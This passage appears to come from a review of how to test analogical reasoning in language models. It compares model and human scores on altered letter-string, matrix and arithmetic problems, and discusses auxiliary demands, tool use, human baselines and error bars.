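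Most of the gap would also remain if answers that fit an unintended rule were counted as correct. Lewis and Mitchell examined a sample of wrong answers to the simple problems and found that 39 per cent of people's and 22 per cent of GPT-4's fitted some other rule. Accepting all such answers would raise people's accuracy from 0.75 to about 0.85 and GPT-4's from 0.45 to about 0.57. These estimates are rough because the sample did not reflect how common each kind of error was.

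### Comparing the changes

People and models rarely start from the same score, so their scores on the variant alone can mislead. A fairer measure is how much further the model falls than people do:

```
D = (people on variant − people on original)
    − (model on variant − model on original)
```

If *D* is near zero, the alteration affected both equally. A large positive *D* means that it hurt the model more.

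Lewis and Mitchell also altered the Digit Matrices, and these results show why the measure is useful. In one variant they moved the blank cell from the bottom right-hand corner to a random position. In the other they replaced the digits with symbols. They tested 301 people, along with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the original matrices people scored 0.715 and GPT-4 scored 0.810. With the blank moved, people rose to 0.771 and GPT-4 fell to 0.477:

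```
D = (0.771 − 0.715) − (0.477 − 0.810)
  = 0.056 + 0.333
  = 0.389
```

With symbols instead of digits, people scored 0.704 and GPT-4 scored 0.792:

```
D = (0.704 − 0.715) − (0.792 − 0.810)
  = −0.011 + 0.018
  = 0.007
```

The published confidence intervals put the first difference between roughly 0.34 and 0.43 and the second between about −0.04 and 0.05. Each person solved ten problems, but these ranges were calculated as if every answer were independent. They are therefore somewhat too narrow, though no plausible correction would make the first difference disappear.

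GPT-4 was as robust as people when symbols replaced the digits but not when the blank was moved, so a researcher who had tried only one of these changes would have reached a conclusion that did not hold for the other. The result with symbols is good evidence that GPT-4 did not depend on familiar sequences of digits, but it covers fewer kinds of problem. Symbols have no natural order, so Lewis and Mitchell had to leave out the matrices in which digits rise or fall by a fixed amount, where familiarity with counting would help most.

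It is less clear why moving the blank lowered scores so much. In the original format, the answer is the next thing in the text, which is what a language model learns to predict. With the blank in the middle, the model must use cells on both sides of the gap and then go back to fill it. Lewis and Mitchell checked whether the models could find the blank by showing them one simple matrix nine times, with the blank in a different cell each time. GPT-4 located it every time and GPT-3.5 six times. When the blank was moved in the actual problems, GPT-3.5's score fell from 0.813 to 0.480, exactly as much as GPT-4's. If failure to find the blank were the main cause, GPT-3.5's score should have fallen further than GPT-4's.

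A model's remaining accuracy on altered problems also matters. GPT-4 still solved 48 per cent of the matrices with a moved blank, about three-fifths of its original accuracy. It could hardly have done this by guessing, because it had to write the missing digits itself instead of picking from a list. This result fits Wu and colleagues' mixed conclusion better than the claim that the model had no grasp of the rules. GPT-3's score of under 10 per cent on most of Hodel and West's problems is much harder to reconcile with a general skill.

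### Children, adults and four models

Adults who take part in such studies have decades of practice with puzzles and symbols, so one might suspect that their steady scores reflect experience more than reasoning. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (2026), therefore also tested children between seven and nine, along with 62 adults and four models from 2024. Everyone solved five short letter-string problems in the Latin alphabet, then the same five in Greek letters, and then again in a made-up alphabet of keyboard symbols. In the easiest problem, *a b* becomes *a c* and the solver has to change *g h*. In the symbol version, the list runs

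```
* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ { ? = :
```

and * @ becomes * %. The last symbol has moved one place, so ~ $ should become ~ {.

| | Latin | Greek | Symbols | Change from Latin to symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.89 | +0.01 |
| Children | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.67 | +0.05 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.46 | −0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.48 | −0.37 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.14 | −0.46 |
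| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.27 | −0.52 |

With the Latin alphabet, GPT-4o was far more accurate than the children, but with symbols it was far less accurate. For GPT-4o and the children, *D* is 0.05 + 0.37, or 0.42, about the same as for GPT-4 and the moved blank. The children made plenty of mistakes, but at the same rate whether or not they knew the letters. Only steady accuracy, rather than high accuracy, is evidence that a skill doesn't depend on familiar material.

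Stevenson and colleagues then ran two simpler tests. In the first, they asked the models which symbol came one or two places before or after another. Claude 3.5 did well, and about equally so in all three alphabets, so its drop on the analogies can't be explained by failing to understand the list. Llama 3.1 had trouble with the symbols even on this test, which makes its score on the analogies harder to interpret. In the second test, each problem involved only one rule. All four models could repeat a symbol in any alphabet, which doesn't require knowing the order. In the symbol alphabet, they struggled to move two places forward, or to move backwards at all. The researchers conclude that the models could not build a usable representation of a new ordered list while solving the problem.

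The scoring weakens the result somewhat. Stevenson and colleagues marked an answer wrong if it copied the change literally, as when a solver changes *g h* to *g c* because the example ended in *c*. They accept that such an answer is defensible. No adult or child gave one, but these answers made up 5 per cent of Claude 3.5's total, 8 per cent of Llama's, 13 per cent of GPT-4o's and 21 per cent of Gemma's. Counting them as correct would raise GPT-4o's average over the three alphabets from 0.65 to 0.78, above the children's 0.66. The published figures don't break these answers down by alphabet, so it is unclear how much of the drop they account for. They matter less to whether the models resemble people, because people did not answer this way.

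The procedure also differed between people and models in ways that could have helped or hurt the models. The models saw Greek letters as words ("alpha", "beta") and received a solved one-letter example, while people saw the actual letters and did practice problems. More importantly, the researchers limited each answer to ten tokens, so the models had no room to write intermediate steps. Lewis and Mitchell likewise didn't test prompts that ask for such steps or models trained to produce them. All these results therefore come from models from 2022 to 2024 that had to answer more or less at once. They are relevant to the claims about GPT-3, which also answered at once, but they aren't evidence that a reasoning model from 2026 would fail in the same way.

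### When the variant is unfair

In the best-known test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8k into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They gave these to 25 models but did not check them on people. The prompt included eight worked examples, so the test was not zero-shot even in the narrowest sense. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the 100 originals, in some cases by around 10 percentage points, although GPT-4o's score hardly changed. The researchers took the lower scores as a sign that the models were copying patterns of reasoning from their training data.

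Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models, all of them open. Some problems are harder than others, and the 50 versions of one problem are not independent evidence, so they used a statistical model that gives each problem template its own difficulty. Only eight of the 20 models then showed a statistically significant change.

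The new versions also contained larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues measured number size by adding up the base-ten logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem. A problem with 44 and 58 scores about 3.4, and one with 440 and 580 scores about 5.4. Once they took number size into account, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. They also had models write a short program to do the arithmetic, and larger numbers then stopped mattering. For Phi-2, the drop itself also disappeared, which suggests that this model could work out what to calculate but made mistakes in the calculation.

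Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered arithmetic as an explanation for the drop and thought it too easy to matter. This seems mostly right for one model, Gemma 2 9B, which got 98.9 per cent of its calculations correct on GSM8k and 98.3 per cent on the new versions. In problems with four calculations, that difference would lower its score by about 2 percentage points, but its score fell by 8. Długosz and colleagues agree that larger numbers don't explain this model's drop. It is one of only two models for which they found no better explanation than patterns learned in training.

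The re-evaluation doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected. With only 100 original problems, a score of 85 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 points, so a real drop of a few points could easily go unnoticed. Długosz and colleagues also tested only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under other critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who truly understands a problem will solve it every time, whatever the names in it, so any variation is suspicious. They accept that people's results vary too but believe, without having tested it, that they vary very little on problems this easy.

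Their most striking result came from a different alteration, adding a statement that should make no difference. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88, or 190. Two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Across the whole set, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9 to 63.1 per cent, and that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, from 92.7 to 77.4.

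Some of the added statements are less clearly irrelevant. Another problem asks how much more 10 loaves at $9 cost than 10 muffins at $3, if the buyers mean to give away three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer is $60, because giving items away doesn't change what they cost. Two OpenAI models left out the donated items and answered $39. But the donations are in an "if" clause, and in school arithmetic a condition usually matters. A pupil who gave the same answer might have understood the arithmetic and guessed wrong about what the teacher wanted.

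*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a rerun of this test in March 2026 with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had never released the problems with added statements, so the rerun used 945 new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. On the full set, accuracy fell by almost as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each added statement was irrelevant, and only 117 of the 945 passed. For example, it accepted a discount for buying more items than the customer wanted, but rejected a remark that three of a basketball player's baskets had later been reclassified from three points to two, which plausibly changes his total. On those 117 problems, the models' accuracy fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

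The author takes this to mean that the original findings held in 2024 but no longer describe the best models. But the rerun used the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original paper came out, so progress since then can't explain why that model's drop disappeared. More likely, much of the original drop came from statements that a sensible reader might also have taken into account.

However, the filter may have been too generous to the models, because a language model decided which statements were ambiguous and may have rejected the ones that tend to mislead language models. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, would have kept 36 per cent of the problems instead of 12, and the two judges agreed only moderately better than chance, although the drop was negligible on either selection. With only 117 problems, the test could have missed a loss of three or four points, but it is very unlikely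 to have missed a loss of 30.

People would be better judges than either model of whether a problem is ambiguous. If most people also subtract the small kiwis or the donated loaves, the problem is ambiguous and should be left out of the test. If they ignore the extra statement and the model doesn't, the model has made a mistake that people don't make. Neither the original study nor the rerun tested its problems on people, so the size of the genuine effect in the 2024 models is still unknown.

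## Reasons a capable model can fail a test

In their 2025 reply to their critics, Webb and colleagues accept that GPT-4 does badly on letter strings with a shuffled alphabet, but they deny that this is evidence against its ability to reason by analogy. They argue that such problems also require counting positions in a list, which language models do poorly. A model could therefore find the right relation and still give a wrong answer.

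### GPT-4 with and without code

To test this, they gave problems in Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet to GPT-4 on its own and to a version of GPT-4 that could also write and run Python programs. They also tested 196 people online, who solved six problems each. In this problem, shown with only the parts of the alphabet that the solver needs, the last letter moves two places:

```
Alphabet:  x y l k w b f z t ... q a h v g m ...

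q a h v  becomes  q a h m
k w b f  becomes  ?
```

The version with Python wrote a program to look up each letter's position, counting from zero as Python does. The example became 12 13 14 15 and 12 13 14 17, and the model concluded that the last letter moves two places. It applied the same change to *k w b f*, at positions 3 4 5 6, and got 3 4 5 8, or *k w b t*. Nobody had told it to use code or pay attention to positions.

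GPT-4 on its own solved 21.7 per cent of the problems. GPT-4 with code did about as well as people, with no significant difference between them (P = 0.92). Step-by-step reasoning in words also raised GPT-4's score, but left it well below the scores of people and GPT-4 with code.

The two versions differed in more than their use of code. OpenAI might have given the Python version hidden instructions that helped, and that version could write out its reasoning, whereas the researchers had told plain GPT-4 to give only the answer. Webb and colleagues therefore ran the Python version again and told it not to use code. It solved 22.5 per cent, hardly more than plain GPT-4. This shows that the improvement came from the code rather than the rest of the set-up, but not that counting was the problem. A program also stores intermediate results and carries out every step without slips, so code would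 have helped just as much if GPT-4 had instead struggled to keep track of several steps.

Memorisation probably doesn't explain the success. The training data for this GPT-4 model ran to December 2023, after Hodel and West had published their problems, so it could have included them. But the version with code did about equally well on a newly shuffled alphabet.

"As well as people" is an average over six types of problem, and the results for the separate types are very uneven. The preprint by Webb and colleagues, whose figures differ slightly from the published ones, lists the errors of the version with code. They imply these numbers of correct answers, out of ten in each cell:

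| Type of problem | Interval of one | Interval of two |
|---|---|---|
| Add a letter at the end | 10 | 1 |
| Move the last letter forwards | 10 | 9 |
| Move the first letter backwards | 8 | 8 |
| Delete a repeated letter | 9 | 9 |
| Replace a letter that is out of place | 0 | 0 |
| Sort a jumbled string | 3 | 3 |

The total is 70 out of 120, or 58 per cent. With so few problems, the margin of error is about 9 points, so a modest difference from people could have gone unnoticed.

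In the nine failures in the top row, GPT-4 assumed the interval was one without using code to find it. Webb and colleagues see this as further evidence that counting is the obstacle. They are right if the model tried to work out the interval without code and got it wrong. But the model may have assumed that a sequence continues with the next letter, which would be a mistake about the relation.

The failures on the two problem types in the bottom rows look less serious on inspection, because 22 of the 34 errors followed a valid alternative rule. In one sorting problem, *x k l y w* becomes *x y l k w*, and the solver has to change *h r q a j* in the same way. Sorting gives *j r q a h*, but swapping the second and fourth letters also fits the example and gives *h a q r j*.

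### Whether counting is the obstacle

Webb and colleagues also tested counting directly by asking GPT-4 for the interval between two letters of the shuffled alphabet. The intervals ranged from −2 to 2, and GPT-4 was right only 10.8 per cent of the time, whereas a solver who knew the range and guessed would be right at least 20 per cent of the time. Lewis and Mitchell asked a different version of GPT-4 for a letter's neighbours. Even when the letters involved had moved, it named the next letter every time and the previous one 97 per cent of the time. GPT-4 could apparently find a letter's neighbours, so the interval question may have tested a skill that the analogies don't need, which is expressing a distance as a number.

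Lewis and Mitchell object that solving these problems doesn't require knowing that *b* is the sixth letter, only understanding what "next" and "previous" mean in the given alphabet. This is convincing for intervals of one. With an interval of two, the solver must also keep track of how many steps to take. Lewis and Mitchell asked only about single steps, so their checks don't show whether GPT-4 could manage the longer interval.

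Stevenson and colleagues asked about both. Their four models were worse at finding the letter two places away than the one next to it, so trouble counting may explain why they struggled with the one analogy that used an interval of two. It doesn't explain why they did worst on an analogy that involved the previous letter, which they could usually name when asked. GPT-4o was also good at finding neighbouring letters in the Greek alphabet, yet it solved far fewer of the analogies with Greek letters than with Latin ones. But Stevenson and colleagues asked only five questions per rule, so they could have missed a moderate weakness.

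The Digit Matrices results are even harder to account for with the counting explanation. Moving the blank cell made GPT-4 much less accurate, although the digits kept their usual order and the rules stayed the same. Webb and colleagues could point to some other demand, such as having to use cells that come after the blank, but this second explanation would need its own evidence.

A rival explanation for the letter-string failures is that models without a reusable abstract concept, in this case "next", struggle to generalise to new material. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) suggest this in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, where they found that the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B fell further the more the alphabet departed from the usual one. Difficulty with counting could produce the same decline, though, because a model that has memorised the usual positions will still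 be right about the letters that haven't moved.

Counting plausibly explains part of the difficulty with intervals of two, but it is a weak explanation for intervals of one and hardly applies to the matrices.

### What a success with code shows

GPT-4 with code solved the problems zero-shot in the prompt-only sense, because it was given no worked examples. Nothing suggests that OpenAI trained it on shuffled-alphabet analogies either. Whether it solved them zero-shot in the strict sense is less clear. The alphabet was new, but the program replaced the letters with their positions, which turned each problem into a very familiar kind of number puzzle. The unfamiliar part was working out how to translate the problems, and GPT-4 did that without help.

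The code also changes what the claim is about. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out that an ability may be missing from a bare model but present in the system of model and surrounding software. They compare this to the view that a notebook someone reliably consults is part of their thinking. Someone who holds this view can credit the whole system with analogical reasoning. But the 2023 claim was about GPT-3 on its own, so a later model's success with a tool is only indirect evidence for it.

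The two sides also disagree about whether turning letters into numbers is part of analogy or a way to avoid it. Webb and colleagues reply that people often solve difficult problems by re-expressing them, and that analogy itself means understanding an unfamiliar problem through a more familiar one. Lewis and Mitchell answer that Hofstadter and Mitchell designed letter strings so that arithmetic would play no role. A survey, *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), supports Webb and colleagues in treating re-representation as one of the processes involved in analogy. But it also attributes the models' failures with new alphabets partly to this process, so by its account those failures do count against analogical reasoning.

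Webb and colleagues treat converting letters to numbers as a separate task when GPT-4 fails and as humanlike reasoning when it succeeds. These positions are consistent if choosing to convert the letters is part of analogy and looking up their positions is not. GPT-4 chose to convert the letters and used Python to look up the positions. Researchers could check whether it chose the same strategy in the step-by-step answers it gave without code. If it did, and then miscounted, the defence would be much stronger.

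### Three kinds of misleading failure

Millière and Rathkopf give a more general account of such cases. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a failed test always means the model lacks the ability. They distinguish three causes of failure in a capable model.

The most familiar reason is an auxiliary task demand, something a test requires that is not part of the ability it is meant to measure. For example, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two ways to test whether a model is sensitive to grammar. One is to show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which sentence is better. The other is to check whether the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Models often did better on the second test. A model can evidently track grammar without being able to answer questions about it, much as a young child can.

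Millière and Rathkopf take two conditions from this example. The demand must lower performance, and it must be conceptually independent of the ability being tested. They think counting may meet both. People also have to count steps along the alphabet, but they can look back at it as they go, so the demand may lower their performance less.

But they also say that the cause of the failure must lie in parts of the system that do not explain its normal successes. This makes the counting defence harder to establish. If GPT-4 solves ordinary letter strings by relying on the memorised order of the alphabet, then its failure with a new order comes from what normally makes it succeed. Webb and colleagues would have to show that GPT-4 does not rely on the memorised order in this way.

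The second cause is a limit on how much computation the model can do before it answers. A language model does a fixed amount of work for each token, so a model that must answer at once can't carry out a long series of steps. Writing intermediate steps lets it do more computation. Millière and Rathkopf also describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation without writing anything. It had to fill the blank in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars "because the ____ were too big". After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks", which is correct. Only the number of repetitions changed, so its first answer was not evidence that it couldn't solve the problem.

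GPT-4 probably had some of its trouble with shuffled alphabets because it lacked room to write out intermediate steps, since step-by-step prompting helped. GPT-3 had to answer at once, which also limits what anyone can claim about it. Both Webb's group and Lewis and Mitchell regard simple prompts without such aids as the most appropriate test of zero-shot analogy. If they are right, a model that needs to write out steps has not yet passed that test, even though it may have the ability.

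The third cause is interference, in which a model has learned a sound method but another process disrupts it. Small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock, can learn a general procedure while they still hold memorised answers to the training problems. Until further training removes those answers, they interfere with the procedure on new problems.

A memorised alphabet might interfere with a shuffled one in the same way, by making *l* seem the natural letter after *k*, but this is at most a minor cause of failure. If it were a major cause, models should do better with symbols, which have no memorised order, but they did worst with them. Symbols do have an order in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. When Stevenson and colleagues arranged their symbols in that order, Claude and Gemma improved somewhat, but the overall result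 stayed the same.

### Doubting failure as readily as success

Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers often ask whether a language model has passed a test without having the ability it measures, but seldom ask whether a model has failed despite having that ability. They suspect researchers do this out of a reasonable wish to avoid anthropomorphism, but argue that adopting one bias doesn't correct another.

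Some of this asymmetry is justified, because the burden of proof is on whoever claims that a model has a new ability. But that only justifies withholding belief in the ability. Hodel and West would have to rule out other explanations for GPT-3's low scores before concluding from them that it could not reason by analogy.

A related bias, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, affects how people judge a model's successes. They assume that a method can't be general if it differs from the human one, even when the model does as well as people. Millière and Rathkopf reply that a method should be judged by whether it is robust and works on new cases. A child doesn't solve letter-string problems by looking up positions with a program, as Webb and colleagues admit, but this method should work for any alphabet that the prompt lists. Webb and colleagues didn't try it on alphabets of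 symbols, which would have been a good test.

People are the only undisputed example of thinking in language, and models learn from text people wrote. These facts could be taken as reasons to make human thought the standard, and Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities. But if the definition of an ability included how the human brain implements it, no computer could ever have it, and there would be nothing left to find out by experiment.

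### How to keep the defence testable

If defenders of a model can name a new auxiliary demand after each failure, no test result can count against the ability they claim for it. In 2023, Webb and colleagues attributed GPT-3's failure on the gumball problem to a lack of physical understanding, and they later attributed the failures on shuffled alphabets to difficulty with counting. Both explanations may be correct.

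Critics can prevent this by asking defenders to do four things. Before the test, defenders should name the demand and say which problems involve it. They should measure it separately, with questions that require the same operation as the analogy and nothing else. They should then predict how far the score will recover without the demand, and remove it while leaving the analogy intact.

Webb and colleagues proposed difficulty with counting as the explanation only after Hodel and West had reported the failures. They tested the model's counting, though perhaps with the wrong question, and removed the need to count by giving the model a tool that does much more than count. A cleaner way would be to print a number next to each letter of the shuffled alphabet and still ask for an answer in letters. The model would still have to find the relation and apply it, but it would no longer need to count.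 A control version with meaningless labels in place of the numbers would show whether any extra text has the same effect.

The result would also show how much of the failure the demand explains:

```
share explained = (score with demand removed − score on variant)
                  / (score on original − score on variant)
```

Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of the ordinary problems and 20 per cent of the shuffled ones. If the numbers raise its score on the shuffled problems to 50 per cent, counting explains 30 of the 40 lost points. If they raise it only to 25 per cent, counting explains 5 of the 40, and the defence has largely failed.

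The prediction should also cover problems that do not involve the demand. Numbering the alphabet should not help a model delete a repeated letter, and help with counting should not restore the accuracy lost when the blank in a matrix is moved. If either did, something other than counting would be responsible for the improvement.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models have much more room for intermediate steps than GPT-4 had, so testing them would be a natural way to check these explanations. But a search of research papers up to late 2026 found no study that tested reasoning models on letter-string problems with a shuffled alphabet.

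The nearest results concern matrices. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *I-RAVEN-X*, made a harder version of a set of text-based matrix problems, with rows of ten cells instead of three and values up to 1,000 instead of 10. They tested two reasoning models from early 2025, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, along with the older GPT-4 and Llama 3. Most of the difference was in the rules that involve arithmetic. The table shows the percentage of values governed by such rules that each model got right:

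| Model | Standard matrices | Long rows, values up to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.6 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45.0 | 0.4 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 86.1 | 60.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.8 | 65.8 |

The reasoning models kept most of their accuracy with only one query per problem. The older models lost nearly all of theirs, even though the researchers queried them 21 times per problem. This fits the idea that GPT-4 failed because it lacked room to calculate. But the reasoning models were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more room to calculate.

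On the standard matrices, o3-mini's arithmetic score rose from 74.4 to 86.1 per cent when it could write about 10,000 tokens per problem instead of 5,400. On the hardest matrices, it wrote 19,400 tokens instead of 7,200 and did no better, so something other than a lack of computation held it back there.

These matrices are longer and use larger numbers, but they don't change a familiar convention, so they are not counterfactual tasks. Camposampiero and colleagues also made the information uncertain by adding ten irrelevant attributes to each cell and replacing the exact values with probabilities. Either change alone lowered accuracy on whole problems by 5 to 20 percentage points. With both changes, o3-mini's accuracy fell from 81 to 17 per cent and DeepSeek R1's from 83 to 23 per cent. Guessing would give 12.5 per cent.

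The researchers suggest that the prompts may have become too complex for the models to find the pattern, or that the models are bad at reasoning with several uncertain quantities. Prompt complexity would be an auxiliary demand, while weakness with uncertainty would be a real limit on the models' reasoning. The researchers did not test people, who might also do little better than chance on such problems.

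## Comparing models with people

A human baseline is the results of people tested on the same problems as the model. It would show how scores like o3-mini's 17 per cent on the hardest of those matrices compare with people's. It can also show that an altered problem is fair, if people find it no harder than the original. Anyone who claims that a model has reached human-level accuracy, as Webb and colleagues did for GPT-3, needs a human baseline.

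### Adults, children and GPT-3

Hodel and West also object to inferring reasoning from accuracy. They argue that a comparison with people can neither support nor refute zero-shot reasoning, and give the example of adults who outscore children although both can reason. They don't accept that human standards apply to language models until someone has shown it, and assume it only for the sake of argument.

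The example shows that a solver can do worse than adults and still reason, but that is only half of the conclusion. A student with a stolen answer key would illustrate the other half, that a solver can do better than adults without reasoning.

People are the only solvers known to have the ability being tested, so their scores are the best available guide to the numerator of the likelihood ratio, which is how probable a score is for a solver with that ability. Their scores don't help estimate the denominator, which is how probable the score is for a solver without it, because a model that has memorised the answers might get everything right. GPT-3's large lead over the students on the multiple-choice matrices is therefore hardly better evidence of reasoning than a tie would have been.

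If a model scores lower than people, that is some evidence, though weak, that it lacks the ability being tested. If nearly everyone who can reason, including children, scored above 60 per cent on a set of problems and a model scored 5 per cent, the model would probably lack the ability, unless another demand of the task, such as counting, caused it to fail.

The argument does not affect the other uses of a baseline. To check that a variant of a problem is fair, researchers compare the same people's scores on both versions. Children can serve as well as adults for this, even if their scores are lower, as long as they do equally well on both versions. The argument also does not affect the claim that GPT-3 was more accurate than a certain group of students, because that claim does not depend on any view of reasoning, although it depends heavily on who was in the group.

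### Which people

Three teams tested people on the original analogy problems. Webb et al. and Hodel and West recruited students, while Lewis and Mitchell recruited paid participants through the online platform Prolific.

| Study and task | People | Reward | Problems each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues, matrices | 40 UCLA students | course credit | 32 |
| Webb and colleagues, letter strings | 57 UCLA students | course credit | 28 |
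| Webb and colleagues, stories | 54 UCLA students | not stated | 18 |
| Hodel and West, letter strings | 121 University of Washington students | extra course credit | 18 |
| Lewis and Mitchell, letter strings | 263 on Prolific | $7 | 14 |
| Lewis and Mitchell, matrices | 301 on Prolific | $6 | 10 |
| Lewis and Mitchell, stories | 245 on Prolific | $6, plus $1 per correct answer | 6 |

The people on Prolific had to be native English speakers in one of six English-speaking countries, with a perfect approval record on the platform. Each also answered two simple questions to check that they were paying attention, and knew they wouldn't be paid if they failed. Ten people in the three studies failed. Webb and colleagues describe no such checks, but they excluded three of the 43 students who took the matrix test, who got nearly everything wrong and seemed to be answering at random. Excluding them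 made it harder for GPT-3 to outscore the students, whose average would have been 7 per cent lower if those three had been included with scores of zero.

The Washington students did slightly better than the UCLA students on the original letter strings. Lewis and Mitchell found a larger difference. Their participants beat the UCLA students on the simplest letter strings and on the matrices, though not on the harder letter strings. Lewis and Mitchell suggest that differences in the participants or the procedure may explain this. Their participants also had much less to do, with 10 matrices each instead of 32.

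GPT-3 would probably still outscore people on the matrices with the new baseline. Lewis and Mitchell could no longer test GPT-3, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closely matched its earlier scores and still beat the people on Prolific by almost ten percentage points.

GPT-3's lead over people on letter-string problems is less secure. It came mainly from the simplest problems, and on those, participants recruited through Prolific did significantly better than GPT-3, even with the ordinary alphabet. The prompt may explain part of this reversal, because it called the alphabet fictional, and Hodel and West had found that GPT-3 did worse with such a line in the prompt. Still, the original comparison showed at most that GPT-3 did better than 57 students in Los Angeles.

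Human baselines on the same test can differ between groups of people. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, a study without language models, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave people 75 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, an AI test in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Forty people recruited through a university job board, who earned $30 and were supervised on a video call, solved 89.5 per cent. Another 220 people, who worked unsupervised through the platform Mechanical Turk for $5 and a small bonus per correct answer, solved 80.1 per cent. A model that scored 85 per cent would exceed the human baseline only if it were compared with the second group.

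This gap is nearly five times its standard error, which is roughly how far a figure would typically move if researchers repeated the study with other people from the same source, so chance in who signed up doesn't explain it. But the groups also used different screens, and many people in the larger group ran out of time before the last puzzle, so the gap can't be attributed to the people alone. The larger group's average would have been even lower if Ahn and colleagues had not dropped 13 people who solved ten puzzles or fewer.

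### Instructions and practice

People and models also tend to receive different help. In Webb's study, only the students saw an example before the matrix problems. It used a rule that was also in the test, in which a digit stays the same along a row or column. This can only have helped the students, so it doesn't explain why GPT-3 beat them. In Hodel and West's study, only the students got an extra example for the shuffled alphabet, and they did better than the model, so the extra help could explain the result.

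A dispute about grammar shows how much instructions and examples can affect a comparison between models and people. In the sentence "The actors that the boy near the cameras admires are late", the verb "are" has to agree with "actors", although two other nouns come between them. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people handled difficult nested sentences like this better than language models did. But the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models were tested without any such preparation. In 2023 Lampinen repeated the test with a few examples in the models' prompt, to match the help people had received. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

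Lampinen's result removes the evidence that people had an advantage, but it isn't zero-shot in Brown and colleagues' sense, because the prompt contained examples. Researchers who want to test a model zero-shot can't simply take the examples away from people too. A language model will continue a matrix that breaks off after an opening bracket, but a person would wonder what to do, so identical wording doesn't guarantee equal conditions. A reasonable compromise is to give both people and the model an example that explains the format but not the rules being tested. Webb and colleagues gave students such an example for the letter-string problems but didn't give it to GPT-3.

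Lewis and Mitchell tried a prompt modelled on their instructions for people, including a solved problem in a reordered alphabet, but all three GPT models did better with Hodel and West's short prompt. The lack of one practice problem therefore probably doesn't explain the models' failures with new alphabets. Lewis and Mitchell also reported each model's results with the best of three prompts, while people had only one set of instructions, which if anything favoured the models.

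### Uncertainty over people and over problems

A comparison between a model and people is uncertain because other people might have scored differently, and because other problems might have suited the model better or worse. Testing more people reduces only the uncertainty about people.

Suppose a model solves 80 per cent of some problems and people solve 70 per cent on average. Individual people's scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. For each problem, the researcher marks the model's answer as 100 or 0 and subtracts the percentage of people who solved that problem. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 35 points. If everyone solves the same problems, the standard error of the model's ten-point lead is about

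```
√( 20² / number of people  +  35² / number of problems )
```

This leaves out a small term for people's chance slips on single problems. Multiplying the result by 1.96 gives the 95 per cent margin of error:

| People | Problems | Standard error | Margin on the ten-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 8.4 | ± 16.5 |
| 400 | 20 | 7.9 | ± 15.5 |
| 40 | 200 | 4.0 | ± 7.9 |

Using ten times as many problems makes the lead clearly distinguishable from zero, whereas testing ten times as many people hardly helps. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two models by subtracting their scores problem by problem, because if both do badly on the same problems, much of the uncertainty about the choice of problems cancels out. The same holds for comparing a model with a group of people.

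The story analogies included too few problems to show whether GPT-4 or people did better. In the "far" version, people on Prolific chose the right story 78 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 did so in 31 of 36 trials, or 86 per cent. For a score *p* on *n* questions, Miller gives the standard error as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 5.8 points here, so the margin of error on GPT-4's score is about 11 points. This calculation understates the margin, because the 36 trials covered only 18 stories, each with the answers in both orders. An earlier version of GPT-4, which Webb and colleagues tested on the same stories, got 27 of 36 right, or 75 per cent, which would put it behind the people on Prolific.

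Several answers about one story, or from one person, are not independent, just as the 50 versions of each problem in *GSM-Symbolic* are not. In Miller's example, a reading test had 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error of a model's score was 0.44 points when he treated every question as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for the shared passages. Standard errors that are too small seem to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found earlier that year that those in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60 per cent too small, which would make the true ones 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

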